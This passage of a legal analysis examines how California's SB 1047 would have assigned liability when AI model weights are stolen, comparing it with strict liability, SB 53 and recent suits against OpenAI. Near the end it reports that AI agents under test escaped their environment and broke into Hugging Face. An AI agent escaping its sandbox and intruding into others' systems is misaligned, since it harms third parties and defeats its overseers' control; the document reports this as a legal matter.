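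A developer would have owed damages for poor security only if that security had let the thieves in and the stolen model had contributed to the harm. If a developer left a server unpatched but the thieves got the model by bribing an engineer, the unpatched server would not have caused the theft. A developer that waited a week to report a theft would have violated the bill, but it would have owed damages for the delay only if an earlier warning could have prevented some of the harm.

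### "Creation, storage, use, or release"

The bill required a link between the model and a critical harm, and also between that harm and the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model. Calvin listed the second requirement among the August amendments and presented it as a clarification, since ordinary tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) already requires such a link.

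The word "storage" in the bill appears to cover careless safekeeping. After the theft of an unreleased model, a developer could have argued that it had never released the model or used it to hurt anyone, but it could hardly have denied storing it. A narrower reading, in which "storage" covers only a model that does damage while on the developer's own machines, is possible but seems unlikely, because the bill required protection against unauthorised access and listed theft as a safety incident.

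However, the exclusion would have done little to protect a careful developer. A model has to be created before a thief can misuse it, so the word "creation" covers nearly every harm in which the model made a real difference. If a spy copied a well-guarded model and used it to shut down a power grid, the result could still have been a critical harm under the bill, but the developer would not have been liable because it had not broken any duty. The supporters' argument therefore depends on the wording of the security clause and gets little support from the rules on causation.

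### Four hypothetical thefts

The outcomes below are an interpretation of the enrolled text. No court endorsed them, and neither did Wiener or the sponsors. They assume the developer reported the theft on time and met its other duties. The last column assumes that strict liability would cover harm done with stolen weights.

| Theft | Damages under SB 1047 | Large penalty under SB 1047 | Damages under strict liability |
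|---|---|---|---|
| State hackers defeat strong security and do $600 million of damage | No | No | Yes |
| Thieves use a weakness the lab had ignored and do the same damage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thieves get past weak security but have not yet attacked anyone | No | Probably | No |
| Attackers steal a model that makes no real difference to their attack | No | Only if security was poor | No |

Suppose the state hackers use the model to attack a power grid, and it helps cause damage above the bill's $500 million threshold. The developer had reasonable protections, so it did not violate the security clause. The people and businesses that lost money would have had to bear the loss themselves or claim on their insurance. This is the only one of the four thefts in which strict liability would have changed who paid for the damage. The result depends on a court accepting that the security was strong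 even though it failed, and critics of the clause on sophisticated attackers doubted that a court would.

The lab that ignored a weakness is in a much worse position. Perhaps an internal review had warned that a former contractor could still log in to the weight server, and nobody closed the account. If the thieves used that account, the lab's best argument would be that the thieves caused the damage. A similar argument succeeded in the Indiana case of the stolen dynamite, but it would be weaker here because the purpose of the security clause was to keep outsiders from reaching and misusing the model. If a thief's crime always broke the causal link, the attorney general could almost never have won damages for a breach of that clause.

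That lab would also have owed $600 million under strict liability. Under SB 1047 it could have owed more, because the state could also have sought a civil penalty, and punitive damages if the lab's conduct was bad enough. The lab could not have avoided paying by keeping the weights in a subsidiary with no money. The bill required courts to hold affiliated companies all responsible, as far as the law allowed, if they had unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability and this would have frustrated recovery.

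If thieves had taken the weights but not used them, nobody outside the company would have suffered a loss. The attorney general could still have sought a large penalty if the phrase "theft or misappropriation of property" covered the weights. The bill's definition of a safety incident applied the words "theft" and "misappropriation" to model weights, which suggests that the drafters thought weights could be stolen. The bill also let developers redact trade secrets from their published plans, and the weights of an unreleased model are probably a trade secret.

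A developer would have replied that the penalty provision was about harm to others. The phrase follows "death or bodily harm to another human", and it seems odd to fine a company for a theft in which it was the victim. But the state probably has the better reading, because the provision did not require the property to belong to someone else, and the public has an interest in keeping dangerous weights away from criminals even if a company owns them. If a court rejected that reading, the state could have argued that a dangerous model in criminal hands was "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", which would have been easier to prove if the thieves were known to be planning an attack.

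A careless developer whose carelessness had led to no harm would have owed nothing under strict liability, which applies only once there is harm. SB 1047 was stricter on such developers, but more lenient on those who had taken reasonable care when harm occurred anyway.

Calvin gave an example close to the attack in which the stolen model made no difference. He imagined a bad actor who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The original developer would not be liable, because access to its model had not helped. Strict liability leads to the same result, since the claimant must still prove causation. But the exclusion applied to harm, not violations, so if the attackers had got in through poor security, the state might still have sought a penalty for the theft.

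Real cases would often have been less clear. A stolen model might save attackers a month of work, or let five people do the work of twenty. The bill did not define how much help was "material", and expert witnesses would probably have disagreed about what the attackers could have done without the model.

### Whether developers were already liable

In his July letter, Wiener also answered critics who said the bill exposed developers to lawsuits. He wrote that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under existing tort law, and that the liability in SB 1047 was "profoundly smaller and more narrow". He was right in several ways, because existing law covers models of any size and harm of any amount, and injured people can sue without waiting for the attorney general. He had also acknowledged in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that this area of law was "new and unsettled".

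His comparison is weaker for theft, because California negligence law does not usually hold people responsible for crimes that strangers commit. A claimant generally has to show something more, such as a special relationship between the defendant and the victim (like that of landlord and tenant) or conduct by the defendant that made the crime more likely. This is why the tow truck's owner owed a duty to the people killed by the thief who took it, while the body shop owed none to the passenger of the thief who stole from it. Once there is a duty, the defendant can be liable even though a criminal did the damage, especially if the crime was foreseeable.

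Victims of a stolen model would compare the lab to the tow truck business. They would argue that the lab, too, had something unusually dangerous that thieves had an obvious reason to want, and made it easy to steal. The lab would point out that a thief can drive a truck into a bus stop within minutes, whereas the thief of a model may have to retrain it, choose a target and plan an attack, perhaps over many months. It is hard to predict which side would win. If the lab won on this point, the victims would lose their case before a jury had considered whether the lab's security was any good.

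SB 1047 would have removed this obstacle for the attorney general, because its security clause itself imposed a duty on developers. The bill could therefore have created liability in theft cases where existing law might have provided none, even though the standard was still reasonable care.

Developers would have faced both kinds of liability, though Wiener wrote as if they would face only one. Section 22608 of the bill made its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws and left existing remedies in place. The bill might also have helped private claimants, since California courts can presume that someone who broke a safety law was negligent if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury.

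Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied to Wiener on 2 August that the bill did create new liability. The firm argued that existing liability was limited because contracts govern most use of software. It cited the 2022 case *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*, in which the California Supreme Court described a rule against negligence claims for "pure economic loss" where a contract applies. Pure economic loss is money lost without any injury or damage to property, such as the sales a shop misses when its payment software fails.

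This is a fair point about a developer's customers, but it has little to do with theft. If attackers steal a company's model and use it in a cyberattack that cuts off a hospital's power, a patient injured as a result has no contract with the company, and the injury is not a pure economic loss.

The firm could have argued more persuasively that California courts often reject strangers' claims for purely financial losses too. In a 2019 case about a gas leak near Los Angeles, the state's Supreme Court ruled against local businesses that had lost income but suffered no injury or property damage. Much of the cost of a $600 million attack on a power grid could be lost income of this kind. SB 1047 did not exclude such losses from damages, and it voided any contract term that waived liability for a violation or shifted it to customers.

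Andreessen Horowitz was also right that the bill, which lawmakers had not yet narrowed, added duties, audits and penalties that tort law did not impose. But the firm overstated the attorney general's power when it wrote that he could "impose" these penalties, since he could only ask a court for them.

### The case for strict liability

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) supported an early version of the bill in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, but argued that its liability rule did not go far enough. He thought developers should pay for harm even if they had taken every required precaution.

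He began with the fact that nobody knew how to make the most advanced models reliably safe. A legal duty can require only precautions that people have thought of, and the attorney general would struggle to prove that a safety plan was inadequate if nobody had come up with a better one. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would have a reason to look for better precautions, or to delay a model it could not make safe.

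This argument applies well to security. Because SB 1047 let courts compare developers' safety plans, a lab with bad security would have looked normal if every other lab guarded its weights just as badly. Under strict liability, the lab would still have had to pay for damage after a theft, giving it more reason to improve on its competitors' security or to avoid keeping such a dangerous model.

Strict liability could make some models unprofitable even if they would do more good than harm. A company that develops a model useful for medical research captures only part of the benefit, but under strict liability it might have to pay for all of the harm. Weil replied to the objection that strict liability would discourage innovation by arguing that a model whose benefits exceed its harms should still be profitable, but this assumes that the developer captures enough of the benefit to cover the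 harm.

Weil based his proposal on the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, strict liability applies to an uncommon activity that poses a foreseeable and highly significant risk "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors". Weil argued that training the largest models meets this test.

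Theft fits the test less well, because a thief who plans an attack is not exercising reasonable care. Weil also thought the case for strict liability was strongest when harm came from models' unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behaviour, but a stolen model may do exactly what the thief tells it to. Courts could still follow Alaska's ruling on stored explosives, but they could equally follow Indiana's.

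Strict liability would also not fully compensate victims if the damage exceeded what the developer could pay. Weil proposed compulsory insurance, with higher minimum coverage for more dangerous models. Such insurance might be hardest to buy for theft by states, where strict liability matters most, since insurers often exclude state cyberattacks.

Weil read the bill much as its supporters did. He objected that it held developers liable "only when they fail to adopt specific precautionary measures", so on his reading a careful developer would not have to pay.

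### SB 53 and California's suit against OpenAI

Wiener's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a description of how they protect unreleased model weights, and to follow what they publish. It doesn't set a standard of security, as SB 1047 would have. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million. Developers must report a theft of weights to the state's Office of Emergency Services only if it results in death or bodily injury, and they normally have 15 days. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt.

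Wiener's office said that SB 53 added no new liability for harms. If a lab guarded a model carelessly and thieves used it to do $600 million of damage, the victims would have to rely on existing tort law, which Wiener had called broader than SB 1047. The state could seek a fine under SB 53 if the lab had broken its own published plan.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under older laws on 16 November. Nobody had stolen OpenAI's weights, but the suit gives some idea of what the state can do without SB 1047.

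California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers or obstructs the community at large. Bonta alleged that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and that OpenAI had misled the public about its safeguards.

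Much of this sounds like negligence. Bonta told reporters that the law was simple: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). But the complaint's first page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance provision, not the Civil Code section that requires ordinary care. The suit therefore rests on existing law and an argument about inadequate safeguards, but it does not directly test whether a developer owes a duty of care to people hurt by a stolen model.

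The remedies also differ from those in SB 1047. Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants a court order against unfair practices, the return of money people lost to them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices. Barmann wrote that the suit also seeks damages, but the complaint's title does not mention them.

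OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. A comparison with other labs would also have been relevant under SB 1047.

Other claimants have sued OpenAI for negligence. Florida's suit, filed in June 2026, includes two counts of negligence and two of product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman's suit for negligence and defective design over a ChatGPT user's stalking. These suits support Wiener's point that people could already take developers to court, and the product liability claims may not require proof of carelessness. But they concern a service that OpenAI offered to the public. Someone injured by a thief's copy of an unreleased model would find it harder to claim product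 liability, which generally applies to products a company has put on the market.
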